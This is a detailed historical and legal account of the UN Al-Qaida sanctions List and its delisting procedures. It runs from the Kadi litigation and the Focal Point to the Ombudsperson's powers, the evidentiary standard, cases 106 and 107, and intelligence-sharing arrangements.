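The EU had until 3 December 2008 to repair the defects the Court had found. It did not obtain the Committee's file, and may not have asked for it. In October the Committee released a summary of its reasons for listing Kadi, which reached him through France. He replied on 10 November that Swiss, Turkish and Albanian authorities had looked into the allegations and decided not to pursue criminal investigations, and he enclosed documents to show it. He complained that some of the allegations were too vague to answer, and asked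 to see the evidence behind the summary and comment on it.

The Commission did not give him the evidence. Eighteen days later, on 28 November, it adopted the regulation that kept his assets frozen. *Yassin Abdullah Kadi & Al Barakaat International Foundation v. Council & Commission* (2009), a note in an American law journal, identifies it as the 101st amendment to the EU's list. The Commission had told Kadi what the Committee accused him of and received his answer, but it considered itself bound by the Committee's findings, so his answer could not have changed the outcome. Kadi filed a new case on 26 February 2009, and the EU courts ruled in his favour in 2010 and again in 2013.

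## 2005–2009: States hesitate to enforce the list and the Council tries smaller reforms

The lawsuits would damage the Committee most if they made governments less willing to enforce the List. By 2009 many diplomats and scholars believed this was already happening, but Cortright (2009), in *Patterns of Implementation*, tested the belief and found it only partly true. A government could refuse to apply the sanctions, apply them slowly or badly, or apply them but stop proposing new names. The evidence is far stronger for some of these responses than for others.

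Much of the evidence comes from the Monitoring Team, the expert group that advises the Committee and reports on how states apply the sanctions. Critics had accused the Team's predecessor of ignoring the Committee's concerns and reading its own mandate too broadly, and that mandate lapsed in 2004 (International Peace Institute, 2012). The new Team had to work more closely with the Committee, so it had little reason to exaggerate when it wrote that states found the Committee unfair.

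### Refusal and the Swiss motion

Cortright reviewed the Team's reports up to October 2009 and named no government that had openly refused to freeze a listed person's assets on grounds of fairness. The closest he found was a remark by the Team in May 2009 that some states disregarded the regime "because they believe it ineffective, and some have questioned its legitimacy". The Team did not name those states there, and it linked their disregard to ineffectiveness at least as much as to unfairness.

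Switzerland came closest to openly refusing to enforce the list. Dick Marty, a Swiss senator, had investigated the blacklists for the Council of Europe. According to the Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *Dick Martys neuster Fall spielt in New York* (2007), he argued that the European members of the Security Council had violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and that Switzerland should ignore the UN's orders in case of doubt. He was moved to act by the case of Youssef Nada, an Egyptian-Italian banker who lived in Campione, a tiny Italian exclave surrounded by Switzerland. The travel ban confined Nada there for almost eight years, until the Committee removed him from the List in late 2009.

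The Swiss Senate passed Marty's motion unanimously on 8 September 2009, according to Swissinfo's *UN terrorism blacklists targeted by Senate* (2009). Under the motion, according to *Addressing Challenges to Targeted Sanctions* (Biersteker and Eckert, 2009), Switzerland would from 2010 stop applying the sanctions to anyone who had spent more than three years on the List without coming before a court, had no independent body to appeal to, faced no indictment, and had not been the subject of new incriminating evidence since being listed. The House passed it on 4 March 2010, by 79 votes to 31. Micheline Calmy-Rey, the foreign minister, opposed the motion because UN sanctions bind every member, and she told the House that the UN had just reformed its delisting procedure, Swissinfo reported.

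The government never carried the motion out as Marty intended. In 2022 a senator proposed dropping it because he saw no hope that the government could carry it out, but parliament has kept extending the deadline, most recently in 2024 (Ammann, Flückiger and Schnyder, *Non-application des sanctions de l'ONU*, 2025). The motion was therefore a conditional threat by a country with no seat on the Security Council. It would not cover most listed people if the UN created a reviewer that Swiss politicians accepted as independent.

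### Slow and faulty enforcement

The evidence of poor enforcement is much stronger, but most of the failures had causes other than unfairness. In the first two years of the travel ban, no state told the Committee that it had stopped a listed person at its border. The Team later received a few reports of stops, but all were cases of mistaken identity. Yusuf, one of the three listed Swedes, travelled freely around Europe while he was on the List. Border officers often had too little information to identify listed people. In mid-2008, the entries for 77 people lacked at least one of the details that the Team considered the minimum: full name, date of birth, place of birth and nationality.

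The figures for frozen money are even harder to interpret. The total that states reported fell from $93.4 million in January 2006 to $85 million in November 2007. The Team attributed most of the fall to two events: one state found that money it had frozen did not belong to a listed party, and others released Taliban assets to the new Afghan government. The fall is therefore weak evidence that governments were quietly releasing funds. Many states did not think they had to report freezes, and the Team's two reports in 2009 gave no total. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assessed eighteen countries in 2004 and 2005 and found weaknesses in how every one of them froze terrorist assets.

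Cortright concluded that doubts about due process might reinforce these problems but were not their main cause. This was not the conclusion that would have best suited his sponsors, who included the Swedish, Finnish and Belgian foreign ministries, all of which wanted fairer procedures. A year later, in the UN Security Council's *Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2010), the Team acknowledged that weak laws, lack of capacity and low priority had all undermined enforcement, but called a perceived lack of fairness "the most corrosive issue". It cited no case of a state dropping a freeze for this reason. Its judgment, based on confidential conversations with governments, is best read as a warning about their willingness to enforce the list, rather than as an explanation of the failures it had recorded.

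There were also fewer lawsuits than the alarm about them suggested. The Team knew of 22 listed people and entities that were in court in June 2008. Biersteker and Eckert counted more than thirty challenges by October 2009, about half of them still open, but their count included suits over lists that states had drawn up themselves under a separate resolution. A narrower count in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2025) found eighteen formal challenges to UN listings before the Ombudsperson's office opened in 2010, all but one of them to the List. Some UN officials told Cortright that the suits were a good sign, since nobody would pay lawyers to fight a freeze that had no effect. They had a point, but the suits also took up officials' time. Governments took elaborate steps to make their decisions "litigation proof", and at times focused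 more on procedure than on compliance.

### Reluctance to propose names

Governments said that unfairness made them reluctant to propose names. The Team reported in November 2007 that they often gave legal reasons for not proposing them, particularly when they feared a challenge in court. In May 2009 the Swiss and Liechtenstein missions in New York wrote that states held back because a listing might cause legal problems at home and might "not be reversible", as Belgium had already learned from the case of Sayadi and Vinck.

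The number of new names fell from 77 in 2003 to 44 in 2004, 32 in 2005, 24 in 2006 and 8 in 2007. The Committee added 32 in 2008, when it turned to militant groups in Asia, and 7 in 2009 up to mid-December. Cortright warned against treating the decline as a measure of reluctance. The mass listings of 2001 may have caught the most important targets, armies and police forces had since killed or captured many fighters, and officials may have come to prefer a shorter, more accurate list.

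The Taliban entries are another reason not to credit the fall in new names entirely to concern about unfair procedures. From 2003 to the end of 2009, in the middle of a war, the Committee added only one Taliban name. The United States and the Afghan government had strong reasons to list Taliban commanders, and European judges were not what stopped them. Even Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, was not on the List when an American drone killed him in August 2009. Most likely, the two governments did not think listing would hurt men who financed themselves with opium and bought their weapons across the border. Over the same years the Council steadily lengthened its list for Iran's nuclear programme, to 75 names, so its members were still willing to sanction individuals. Concern about unfair procedures probably explains some of the fall in new Al-Qaida names, but nobody has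 shown how much.

On this evidence, the Council's strongest reason for reform was the risk that European courts would soon order governments to stop enforcing the sanctions, rather than any existing lapse in enforcement.

### Fair and clear procedures

In 2002 the Committee had created one procedure for getting off the List. A listed person could ask the state where he lived or held citizenship to raise his case with the designating state, and if the two states agreed, they could ask the Committee to review it. The procedure was no use to anyone whose own government would not take up the case.

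In September 2005, at the World Summit in New York, the UN's member states called on the Security Council to ensure "fair and clear procedures" for listing, delisting and humanitarian exemptions. The General Assembly cannot give the Council orders, and the phrase was vague enough that a permanent member could vote for it and then argue that better paperwork satisfied it. Still, every government had agreed to the wording, and reformers quoted it for years. The most persistent reformers were a group of mostly European countries, including Switzerland, Sweden, Denmark and Liechtenstein, which became known as the like-minded states.

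The Council first changed what designating states had to tell the Committee. Until resolution 1617, in July 2005, a state could propose a name without sending any supporting information. In resolution 1735, on 22 December 2006, the Council asked designating states for a detailed statement of case, with the parts that could be made public marked. Other Committee members could then read the case for a listing, but the accusing state wrote it and decided how much of it the listed person would see, and nobody independent checked it against the underlying intelligence.

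The rule also came too late for most people on the List. Two thirds of the entries dated from 2002 or earlier, as did the best-known lawsuits. In mid-2008, more than 400 of the 488 names still lacked a full statement.

### A request to the Focal Point

Three days before it adopted resolution 1735, the Council voted unanimously for resolution 1730, which let listed people write to the UN themselves. The Focal Point that received their letters opened in March 2007 and consisted of one programme officer in the UN Secretariat, who processed the paperwork but could not make decisions.

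Suppose a Tunisian businessman living in Tunis wrote to the officer in 2008 to say the United States had proposed him for the list by mistake. If he had asked to be removed before, the officer checked whether the new letter contained new information. The officer then sent it to Tunisia, his state of nationality and residence, and to the United States, the designating state. The Committee's guidelines "urged" both to review the request promptly and say whether they supported or opposed it. The officer did not see the American file, question the businessman or assess his story.

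The Committee still decided by consensus, so the United States could keep him on the List even if Tunisia supported his removal. If neither government took up his case, another member could ask the Committee to consider it. The officer would eventually write to tell him the outcome, but the letter would not give the Committee's reasons or identify the state that had proposed him or any that had objected. He could try again, but he would not know which allegation he had failed to answer.

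*Human Rights and Targeted Sanctions* (Cortright, Lopez and colleagues, 2009) reports the results up to 22 October 2009. The Committee had dealt with Focal Point requests from nine individuals and removed three of them from the List. It had also removed twelve companies and other entities, all in a single decision linked to the removal of one person. Over the same period, seven other individuals came off the List without using the Focal Point, so removal with a government's backing remained more common.

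Cortright and colleagues compared the designating state to a judge asked to acquit someone he has already convicted. The state may have proposed the name after a long process among its own agencies, and agreeing to remove it would mean admitting that they had been wrong. Even so, Cortright and colleagues thought that the Focal Point had done its limited job well and had helped people whose own governments would not act. The Court of Justice had taken a less positive view of the Focal Point in its 2008 Kadi ruling.

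### The review of every name

In resolution 1822, on 30 June 2008, the Council told the Committee to publish a narrative summary of the reasons for each listing and to review all 488 names within two years. The Committee had already tried voluntary reviews. From 2007, any member could request a review of an entry that nobody had updated for four years. The Committee examined two of the 115 entries that qualified.

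The compulsory review was much larger. Under its Austrian chair, the Committee sent 1,540 requests for information to 89 states, received 1,227 replies and held 40 closed meetings between May 2009 and July 2010. It confirmed 380 names, removed 45 and postponed a decision on the other 63. The removed names belonged to 24 individuals, eight of them dead, and 21 companies, charities and other entities. States also supplied enough detail for the Team to propose 465 corrections to the remaining entries.

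Without the review, most of the 45 would probably have stayed on the List, which is evidence that people could remain there for years merely because nobody had looked at their cases. Another 45 people who were dead or reportedly dead stayed on the List because official papers were missing. The Committee had some reason to be cautious about removing them, since the review also found that nine people whom officials had believed dead were alive.

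But the Committee was still reviewing its own decisions under its old consensus rule. States proposed removing 161 names and succeeded with 45. When states disagreed, the Committee tended to give most weight to the designating state. Members who objected did not always give reasons, even to one another, and never published them. Delegates mostly voted on instructions from their capitals. Officials there had settled the difficult cases among themselves before the meeting, and members outside those conversations could do little more than ask for details.

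The permanent members also tried to get names removed from the List. They took part in 123 of the 161 proposals for removal, and the Committee turned down their opinions more often than anyone else's. Because the Committee decided by consensus, even a powerful government that had changed its mind could fail to get a name removed.

The new narrative summaries did not solve the problem of evidence either. The Team drafted them and the designating states approved them. The Team admitted that the summaries often contained "less than obvious justification" even for the original listing, and many did not mention anything the person had done in the previous five years. For several names, the summary was the only substantive information that the whole Committee had. Some members may have seen their own intelligence, but the others had to confirm those names based on a text that anyone could read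 online.

### An expert panel, an ombudsperson or a court

Reformers had been discussing a more independent process since at least 2006. That year Biersteker and Eckert published the first Watson Report, named after their institute at Brown University, with support from Switzerland, Sweden and Germany. They recommended better notice to listed people, better access to the UN, a fair hearing and an effective remedy. Their 2009 update covered options from adjusting the review of names to creating a review body at Security Council level.

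Expanding the Monitoring Team's role was the easiest option. The Team could gather information on each petition and write a report without a recommendation, and by October 2009 the Committee had agreed that the Team should at least gather the information. The Team knew the files and had contacts in many security services. But because it worked for the Committee, this would better inform the Committee without giving petitioners anyone independent to turn to.

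Switzerland, Sweden, Denmark and Liechtenstein proposed an independent panel of experts to check whether listings were valid. A panel would carry more authority than one official, particularly if its members came from different legal traditions, but it would be harder to supply with intelligence because a state would have to trust every member. An ombudsperson, a single official who received petitions and looked into them on behalf of the people concerned, would be easier to reconcile with secrecy. But without the power to decide, that official would need unusual personal standing to change the outcome.

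Judicial review would have come closest to what the Court of Justice wanted. In Germany, the liberal FDP proposed something similar in a motion to the Bundestag. It wanted the government to press for an independent and impartial body that would rule on whether each listing was lawful and could see the incriminating evidence if necessary. The permanent members objected as much to losing power as to disclosing secrets, because a tribunal that could strike names off would have the final say on some of the Council's judgments about who threatens international peace.

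None of these bodies could force a state to hand over its intelligence. A court could remove the name if the state refused, which would give the state a reason to cooperate, whereas a panel or an ombudsperson could only report that it had not seen the intelligence. The option the permanent members resisted most, a court, was therefore the one that would have put the most pressure on them to disclose. In November 2009 Cortright and colleagues described reform as stuck, because a mechanism that fully guaranteed due process was politically infeasible and anything the Council was likely to accept would not guarantee it.

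### The bargaining over resolution 1904

The 2008 *Kadi* ruling put more pressure on the permanent members to act. Before it, the like-minded states, including Switzerland and Sweden, could argue only that the List was unfair and that its reputation was suffering. After it, European judges might well order governments to stop enforcing some listings. Biersteker and van den Herik recall the fear that if Europe stopped, the duty to comply would weaken everywhere else. By late 2009 Kadi was suing again and the *Ahmed* case had reached Britain's Supreme Court.

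Timing also helped, because the Monitoring Team's mandate ran out in December 2009 and the Council had to pass a resolution on the sanctions by then. Austria, which chaired the Committee, and Costa Rica both had seats on the Council that year. Costa Rica's representative had said when resolution 1822 passed that its procedures were not strong enough. Both countries now belong to the like-minded group.

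Weeks before the vote, Cortright and colleagues still expected a modest reform, probably a larger role for the Monitoring Team, with more sweeping changes in 2010 or later. On 17 December 2009 the Council went further and unanimously adopted resolution 1904, which created the Ombudsperson. According to the Charity & Security Network, the State Department's counterterrorism chief praised the resolution, although the department had fought Sweden's reform proposal in 2002.

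In 2019 Filippo Lombardi, speaking for the Swiss Senate's foreign affairs committee, counted the Ombudsperson among the successes of Marty's motion. The Senate's vote, three months before the Council created the office, may have added to the pressure. But the House had not yet voted when the Council acted, and the European litigation threatened many more governments than the Swiss motion did.

The permanent members had conceded that an independent person could look into a case, but the Committee still made the decision. The office had an initial term of eighteen months and covered only the Al-Qaida and Taliban List. People on the Council's other sanctions lists, including those for Iran, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, could still write only to the Focal Point.

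## 2009–2011: The Ombudsperson is created and gains decisive weight

In *Resolution 1904* (December 2009), the UN Security Council created an Ombudsperson who could investigate a listing but had no say in the outcome. The Ombudsperson assisted the Committee by gathering information on each request, questioning the petitioner and setting out the "principal arguments" in a comprehensive report. The Council did not ask for a recommendation. After discussing the report, the Committee decided through its "normal decision-making procedures", which meant consensus, so any one of its fifteen members could still keep a petitioner on the List.

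Even so, the Ombudsperson could do much more than the Focal Point, whose one officer passed letters between governments. She could ask states what they knew, put their questions and her own to the petitioner, and appear before the Committee in person. The Council barred the Ombudsperson from taking instructions from any government.

The Secretary-General chose Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge. She started on 14 July 2010, almost seven months into the office's eighteen-month mandate. *Letter dated 21 January 2011 from the Ombudsperson* (Prost, 2011) reports that she received seven requests in her first six months and accepted six, while the seventh was still under discussion. None had yet reached the Committee for a decision.

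One difficulty was that listed people might not know she existed. The Council told her to write to anyone newly listed whose address was known. The Committee added twelve names in those six months, and only one entry, for Mohammad Ilyas Kashmiri, had an address good enough for a letter. Prost then went through the older entries on the List, which held 485 names in total, and found 111 people and entities she could try to reach.

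### What the Council changed in 2011

In February 2011 the Council welcomed Prost's first report and promised to respond to her requests when it renewed her mandate in June. One of her complaints was that petitioners often did not know which state had accused them. She thought this could put them at "a significant disadvantage" in answering the case, according to the UN News article *Security Council stresses need for due process in Al-Qaida sanctions regime*.

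On 17 June 2011 the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list under a new committee (resolution 1988) and kept the Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida List only (resolution 1989). The 137 individuals linked to the Taliban therefore lost access to her and could once again write only to the Focal Point. Prost said in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Ombudsperson for Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee* (2011) that none of them had ever applied to her. She could only guess at the Council's reasons, but she thought the political talks then under way might suit the Taliban better.

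For the Al-Qaida List, the changes were much more favourable to petitioners. In Resolution 1989 (2011), the UN Security Council gave the Ombudsperson the power to recommend an outcome. If she recommends keeping a name on the list, the sanctions stay. If she recommends that the Committee "consider delisting", the sanctions end sixty days after the Committee finishes discussing her report, unless the whole Committee agrees to keep them. This wording left the Committee formally in charge, but it could no longer keep a name on the list merely by failing to agree.

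The Council applied the same rule to designating states that change their minds. If a state asks the Committee to remove a name it proposed, the sanctions end after sixty days unless every member agrees to keep them. If several states proposed the name, they must all join the request. Under the 2011 rule, the members who kept Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck on the List against Belgium's wishes would have needed the whole Committee to agree.

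Portugal's representative said he had expected stronger wording on time limits and further changes to the Ombudsperson's role (United Nations, 2011), while Russia's representative warned against slackening the fight against terrorism.

### From petition to report

The Council last rewrote the procedure in June 2024, in annex II of resolution 2734. At the same time, it renewed the office for 36 months, by fourteen votes to none with Russia abstaining (United Nations, 2024). The stages still follow the order the Council set in 2009.

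Listed people and companies can apply, as can their lawyers and the estates of listed people who have died. Governments cannot apply on a citizen's behalf. The Ombudsperson first checks whether the petition addresses the criteria for listing. If a man wrote only that the freeze was ruining his family, the Ombudsperson would return his petition and explain that it must address whether he is associated with Al-Qaida. The Ombudsperson also returns repeat petitions that contain nothing new. Richard Malanjum, who became Ombudsperson in February 2022, wrote in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) that petitioners do not have to follow strict formal rules, but that a lawyer helps to keep their arguments clear and consistent. He reported that lawyers had assisted in 64 of the 111 cases accepted by then.

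The Ombudsperson then gathers information by sending the petition to the Committee's members, the designating state, the states where the petitioner lives and holds citizenship, any other state that may have relevant information, and the Monitoring Team. Each state can send information, say whether it supports removal, and suggest questions for the petitioner. In 2009 the Council allowed two months for this stage, and in 2011 it raised the limit to four, with one extension of up to two months. The longer period mainly helped states, which often had to search old files and consult several agencies. The Ombudsperson can shorten the period if the designating states do not oppose removal.

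States do not have to answer the Ombudsperson's questions. Prost reported in July 2011 that no state had ignored hers in any case she had completed, but seven states never replied to Malanjum in the two cases that ended between March and September 2024. Designating states did reply to him, though some sent detailed information and others only stated their position.

The dialogue with the petitioner lasts two months, and the Ombudsperson can extend it once by up to two more. Prost used it to make up for the hearing that listed people had never had. She told each petitioner as much of the case against him as states would let her disclose, and passed his answers to the Committee. In her first case, she emailed the petitioner a detailed list of questions, interviewed him in person with his lawyer present, and followed up by email. She said this was many petitioners' first chance to give their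 side.

In 2011 the Council added that the Ombudsperson should meet the petitioner where possible. Malanjum regards in-person interviews as critical for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind. He travelled for two cases in mid-2024, meeting the petitioner in one and the petitioner's lawyer in the other. He also warned that the UN's cash shortage was making such trips hard to arrange and that losing them would make the process less fair.

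In 2011 the Council also told the Ombudsperson to ask each petitioner to sign a statement declaring that he has no "ongoing association" with Al-Qaida and promising not to associate with it in future. Unlike the pledge the US Treasury asked of the Al Barakaat men in 2002, the statement does not require anyone to admit to a past link, because someone who never had one can truthfully sign it.

The Ombudsperson then writes the comprehensive report, which summarises the information, describes the inquiries and the dialogue, and sets out the main arguments. Since 2011 it has also ended with a recommendation. The Council told the Monitoring Team to help with the drafting, but Prost said in her first report that she would prepare the analysis independently. This was a necessary precaution because the Team had helped write many of the narrative summaries she was checking. Later sections cover classified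 material, which states may withhold from the Ombudsperson.

### The test for keeping a name

In resolution 1904 the Council did not say how strong the evidence against a petitioner had to be, and in January 2011 Prost was still working on a standard. She thought a fair process needed a defined one so that she would assess every case consistently and objectively. She settled on asking whether there is sufficient information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.

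This was a much lower bar than the criminal standard Sweden had proposed in 2002. In the preamble of resolution 1989, the UN Security Council repeated that the sanctions were "preventative in nature" and did not depend on national criminal standards. In a speech published by the United Nations (2016), one of Prost's successors, who had also worked as an international judge, contrasted punishing a crime with preventing one, although she found the work of a judge and an Ombudsperson surprisingly similar.

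Intelligence seldom meets a criminal standard of proof, so an Ombudsperson who insisted on one would have had to recommend delisting people whom states had good reason to fear. The Council would hardly have given much weight to that Ombudsperson's recommendations.

A test of suspicion would have been too weak, because a designating state could have met it by repeating its accusation. Prost wrote that the standard had to reflect the seriousness of the Committee's decisions and the significant effect of the sanctions on the people concerned.

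The Al Barakaat listings predate the office, but they illustrate what the test requires. A commercial directory was credible evidence that a branch existed, but not a reasonable basis for concluding that the man who ran it financed terrorism. The informants' claims about the company's founder, if true, would have been reasonable grounds for listing him, but doubts about the informants' motives made the claims hard to believe.

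One person still has to judge how much information is "sufficient". Lang (2021), in *Non Judicial Adjudication in International Law*, counts the office's "flexible standards of review" among its defects, along with its readiness to admit intelligence without limit. Some flexibility is justified because the evidence ranges from court files of hundreds of pages to a few lines from a security service, and a precise rule might fit one kind of case and make no sense in the other. But a petitioner who does not know how much evidence is enough to keep him on the List will find it hard to decide what he has to disprove.

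### Reviewing the present, not the original decision

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a basis for the listing today. Malanjum wrote in his 2024 report that he relies only on the information he gathers during the review and assumes nothing about what the Committee knew when it added the name. He therefore does not regard his reports as reviews of the original decision.

This follows from the purpose of the sanctions. A freeze is meant to prevent future attacks, so it should depend on whether the person is still a risk, whatever he did twenty years ago. Someone who supported Al-Qaida in the 1990s and has since broken with it can ask for removal without denying his past. The rule is also practical, because in the early years most members saw little or none of the evidence, and an Ombudsperson who tried to reconstruct the Committee's reasoning would often have found nothing to reconstruct.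 The rule probably also made the office easier for the permanent members to accept, because no Ombudsperson would formally declare that the Committee had made a mistake.

The rule can also work against a petitioner. If a state had no good evidence when it proposed a name but has found some since, the Ombudsperson can recommend keeping the name on the list based on the new evidence.

It is also hard on people who should never have been on the List. Malanjum acknowledges that, once a petitioner has given his side, the information may not establish that he ever had a link to Al-Qaida. He finds this unsurprising, since nobody heard the petitioner before listing him. Yet the petitioner receives no formal ruling that the Committee was wrong. The report may say in effect that there was never a case against him, but it concludes only that there is no case now. Lang criticises the office for this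 lack of accountability for the original decision.

Malanjum does not defer to national courts either. Many narrative summaries rely on convictions, but he weighs the information behind a judgment against what the petitioner and others tell him and draws his own conclusions, because the court may have decided a different question by a different standard. This can help a petitioner convicted on weak evidence, but it also means that an acquittal does not guarantee removal. If a state wants a listing to continue, he expects it to provide further information, or at least explain why the old summary still holds.

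### Counting the votes

Committee members read the report, and the Ombudsperson presents it to them in person. Prost said in July 2011 that they seemed to go through her reports "line by line" and had given her "quite a grilling". She added that much of this happened informally and that she wanted more discussion in the Committee's formal meetings. Malanjum has since asked members to send him their questions in writing beforehand.

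Before June 2011, one member could keep a petitioner on the List even if the other fourteen wanted to remove him. Since then, if the Ombudsperson has recommended removal, he comes off unless the members decide by consensus to keep him. One member who supports removal is therefore enough, even if the other fourteen want to keep him.

This is reverse consensus. The Committee's fifteen members must still agree unanimously to act, but the Council changed what happens when they disagree. A designating state could once keep a name on the List without persuading anyone, but after a recommendation to delist, it now has sixty days to persuade every other member that the Ombudsperson is wrong. A single member that trusts the Ombudsperson more than the designating state can defeat the attempt.

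A recommendation to keep the name also takes effect without a vote, and the sanctions continue. A member that disagrees can only submit its own request for removal, which the Committee decides by ordinary consensus.

As a condition of automatic removal, the Council requires the Ombudsperson to give "serious consideration" to the opinions of the designating states, and of others with relevant information, especially those most affected by the conduct behind the listing. States that lost their veto in the Committee therefore kept a right to have their opinions seriously considered before the Ombudsperson's report reaches it. Malanjum has had to explain that he listens to states' opinions but will not tell any government which way he is leaning in a pending case. He also wrote that states should not try to "influence or coax" him towards an outcome.

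The only other way to stop a removal is through the Security Council. If the Committee cannot agree to keep the name, any member can ask its chair to send the question to the Council, which then has sixty days to decide while the sanctions stay in force. The same fifteen states sit in both bodies, but in the Council a resolution passes with nine votes, provided that none of the five permanent members votes against it.

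A permanent member could therefore override the Ombudsperson by asking for the referral and then vetoing a resolution to remove the name. An elected member could also ask for the referral, but could block removal only if at least six other members declined to vote for it. If the draft resolution was instead to keep the name, a permanent member that favoured removal could veto it, and the Council would have decided nothing.

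Resolution 1989 does not settle whether the sanctions end if the Council fails to decide within the sixty days. It keeps them in force "for that period", meaning the sixty days, but also "until the question is decided" by the Council. A lawyer for the petitioner could rely on the first phrase to argue that the sanctions have ended, while a state that wanted to keep the name on the list would rely on the second. The permanent members probably had no strong reason to remove the ambiguity, since it gives a government that dislikes a recommendation an argument for keeping the sanctions.

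In November 2022, the United Nations (2022) reported that no Committee member had referred a case to the Council. The Committee had also never agreed to keep a name that the Ombudsperson wanted to remove, and the United Nations still knew of no reversal in May 2024. We cannot tell from this record how often states disagreed with a recommendation, because both the reports and the Committee's deliberations are confidential. Governments may have accepted results they disliked because a public vote in the Council would have embarrassed them. The Ombudspersons may also have recommended removal only when they had a strong case.

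Lang lists the lack of binding power among the office's defects, and he is legally correct, because the Committee or the Council can still reject any recommendation to delist. In practice, the recommendations have so far had the effect of decisions, because a member that wants to reject one needs the agreement of the other fourteen or a public vote in the Council.

### The letter to the petitioner

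At the end of the process, the Ombudsperson tells the petitioner the outcome. In 2009 the Council required the Committee to explain only its refusals, and only "as appropriate". In 2011 the Council dropped that qualification and told the Committee to give reasons for every refusal. It also told members to give one another reasons whenever they objected to a removal, whereas in 2009 it had only asked them to make every effort to do so.

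People whose delisting requests succeeded had no comparable right to an explanation. When Prost spoke to reporters in July 2011, the Committee had just removed Safet Ekrem Durguti from the List, and she had not yet received a report on its reasons. Someone who has spent years under sanctions may want to know why he was removed, if only to show the reasons to a bank that still refuses to open an account for him.

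The Council addressed this in resolution 2734. Every petitioner, successful or not, now receives a redacted copy of the comprehensive report instead of only a summary. Malanjum wrote that the redactions cover only security concerns and that petitioners get a nearly complete view of the information and reasoning. If he is right, a refused petitioner can see which parts of their answer failed to convince.

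After refusing a request, the Committee is supposed to update the narrative summary, the public version of the case, "where appropriate". Malanjum has repeatedly asked it to consider using his reports for this. Without such updates, the summary may still include allegations that he examined and found weak, and the petitioner may have to answer them again in a new request.

### Cases 106 and 107

Yassine Chekkouri's case, number 107, shows the procedure from start to finish. His request went to the Committee on 23 June 2023. Malanjum, the Ombudsperson, finished gathering information on 23 December and submitted his report on 23 April 2024. He presented it on 21 June, and the Committee removed Chekkouri from the List on 23 August. Two weeks later Chekkouri received formal notice with a redacted copy of the report.

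Case 106 began on 26 May 2023, and Malanjum submitted his report on 26 March 2024. He presented it on 5 July, and the Committee decided that day to keep the petitioner on the List. The petitioner's identity is unknown because the office never publishes the names of people who remain on the List.

| Stage | Limit set in 2009 | Limit set in 2011 | Case 106 | Case 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 2 months, plus up to 2 | 4 months, plus up to 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
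| Dialogue and report | 2 months, plus up to 2 | 2 months, plus up to 2 | 4 months | 4 months |
| From report to presentation | 30 days to read the report | 15 days to read it, and discussion complete within 30 | 101 days | 59 days |
| From presentation to decision | 2 months for the Committee's whole stage | None if the name stays; 60 days if it goes | Same day | 63 days |
| Letter to the petitioner | 15 days after a refusal | 15 days after a refusal | 13 days | 14 days |

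The cases ended differently because of the voting rule. When the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name, the sanctions continue anyway, so the Committee has nothing to wait for. When he recommends removal, the sixty days begin, and Chekkouri's wait was only slightly longer than that. The Committee recorded his removal as its own decision, but the timing suggests that the period ran out without a consensus to keep him. This does not prove that any member objected, as members may have seen no reason to act sooner.

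Chekkouri waited fourteen months from the day his request went to the Committee, and the other petitioner waited a little over thirteen. Both reports took ten months, the maximum under the 2011 limits with every extension, as did the later report in case 108. The extensions were meant for difficult cases, but the Ombudsperson needed all of them in these three.

The longest overrun came after the reports were finished. In 2011 the Council wanted the Committee to finish discussing a report within thirty days of receiving it, but in 2024 two reports were not even presented until 59 and 101 days had passed. The Committee's reading time starts only when it has the report in all six official languages, and Malanjum complained that year that the UN's lack of money was delaying translations, especially of longer texts. That may explain much of the wait, though he does not give a reason for either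 delay in his report. Chekkouri's assets stayed frozen throughout, including the four months after Malanjum submitted his report.

Malanjum has suggested publishing redacted reports in cases that end in removal. He recognised that states might share less information if they expected it to be published, and he planned to raise the idea with the Committee's chair. Without such a change, the public can see the dates of Chekkouri's case but not the reasons for his removal.

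## 2010–2026: How the Ombudsperson handles evidence the petitioner cannot see

Comprehensive reports stay confidential largely because some of their contents come from security services. The Ombudsperson can read intelligence that the petitioner may not see, check it against whatever else is available and question the petitioner about it. In resolution 2734, the Council confirmed that the Ombudsperson must respect any confidentiality conditions the supplying state imposes (Malanjum, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025*), which means the state controls how much the petitioner hears.

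In a hypothetical case, a security service reports that a listed shopkeeper met an Al-Qaida courier in Karachi in March 2009. It learned this from the courier's cousin. The service lets the Ombudsperson read the whole report but forbids any mention of Karachi, the courier or the month, because any of these might identify the cousin. The Ombudsperson can still ask the shopkeeper to account for his travels that year and provide supporting evidence. If hospital records place him in Lyon for all of March, they disprove the allegation, even though he never learns what it was.

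### Access to the file

The Ombudsperson can review secret evidence only if states share it. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson calls access to the classified information behind a listing essential. It adds that this access makes the process fairer even when the Ombudsperson cannot pass the information on to the petitioner, because someone independent has looked at it.

The office signs access arrangements with governments to make it easier for them to share secret material. Each arrangement sets the conditions for sharing in advance, including whether and how the comprehensive report may reflect the material. Malanjum wrote in September 2024 that states that wait until a case is under way have little time to agree terms before the deadlines expire.

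In September 2024 and again in March 2025, he counted 22 agreements and arrangements, plus one ad hoc arrangement. The office's website lists only 21 states besides the one with the ad hoc arrangement, with no explanation for the difference. Switzerland signed first, in February 2011. Belgium, which had tried and failed to get Sayadi and Vinck removed, followed two months later. Twelve of the 21 had signed by August 2012. Only Italy and Iraq have joined since 2017.

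Of the Council's permanent members, Britain signed an arrangement to share classified information with the Ombudsperson in October 2011, and France did so in May 2012. The United States, which had proposed most of the early names for sanctions, signed on 13 November 2015, more than five years after Kimberly Prost started work as the first Ombudsperson. Russia and China are not on the list of signatories, and neither is Sweden, whose protest over the Al Barakaat listings helped start the campaign for reform.

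Fifteen of the 21 are European. None is in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, although many people on the sanctions list live in those regions and their governments may know most about them. Malanjum sent a model arrangement to several governments, including three in Southeast Asia, but had not reported a new signature by March 2025. Syria, then ruled by Bashar al-Assad, gave the ad hoc undertaking in January 2016.

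Most signatories settled for a less formal arrangement, but Austria and Romania concluded formal agreements, which took more than a year to enter into force. The office says that states face practical and legal obstacles to signing either kind. States can share information without signing, and those that sign may still share very little.

### When a state sends only an opinion

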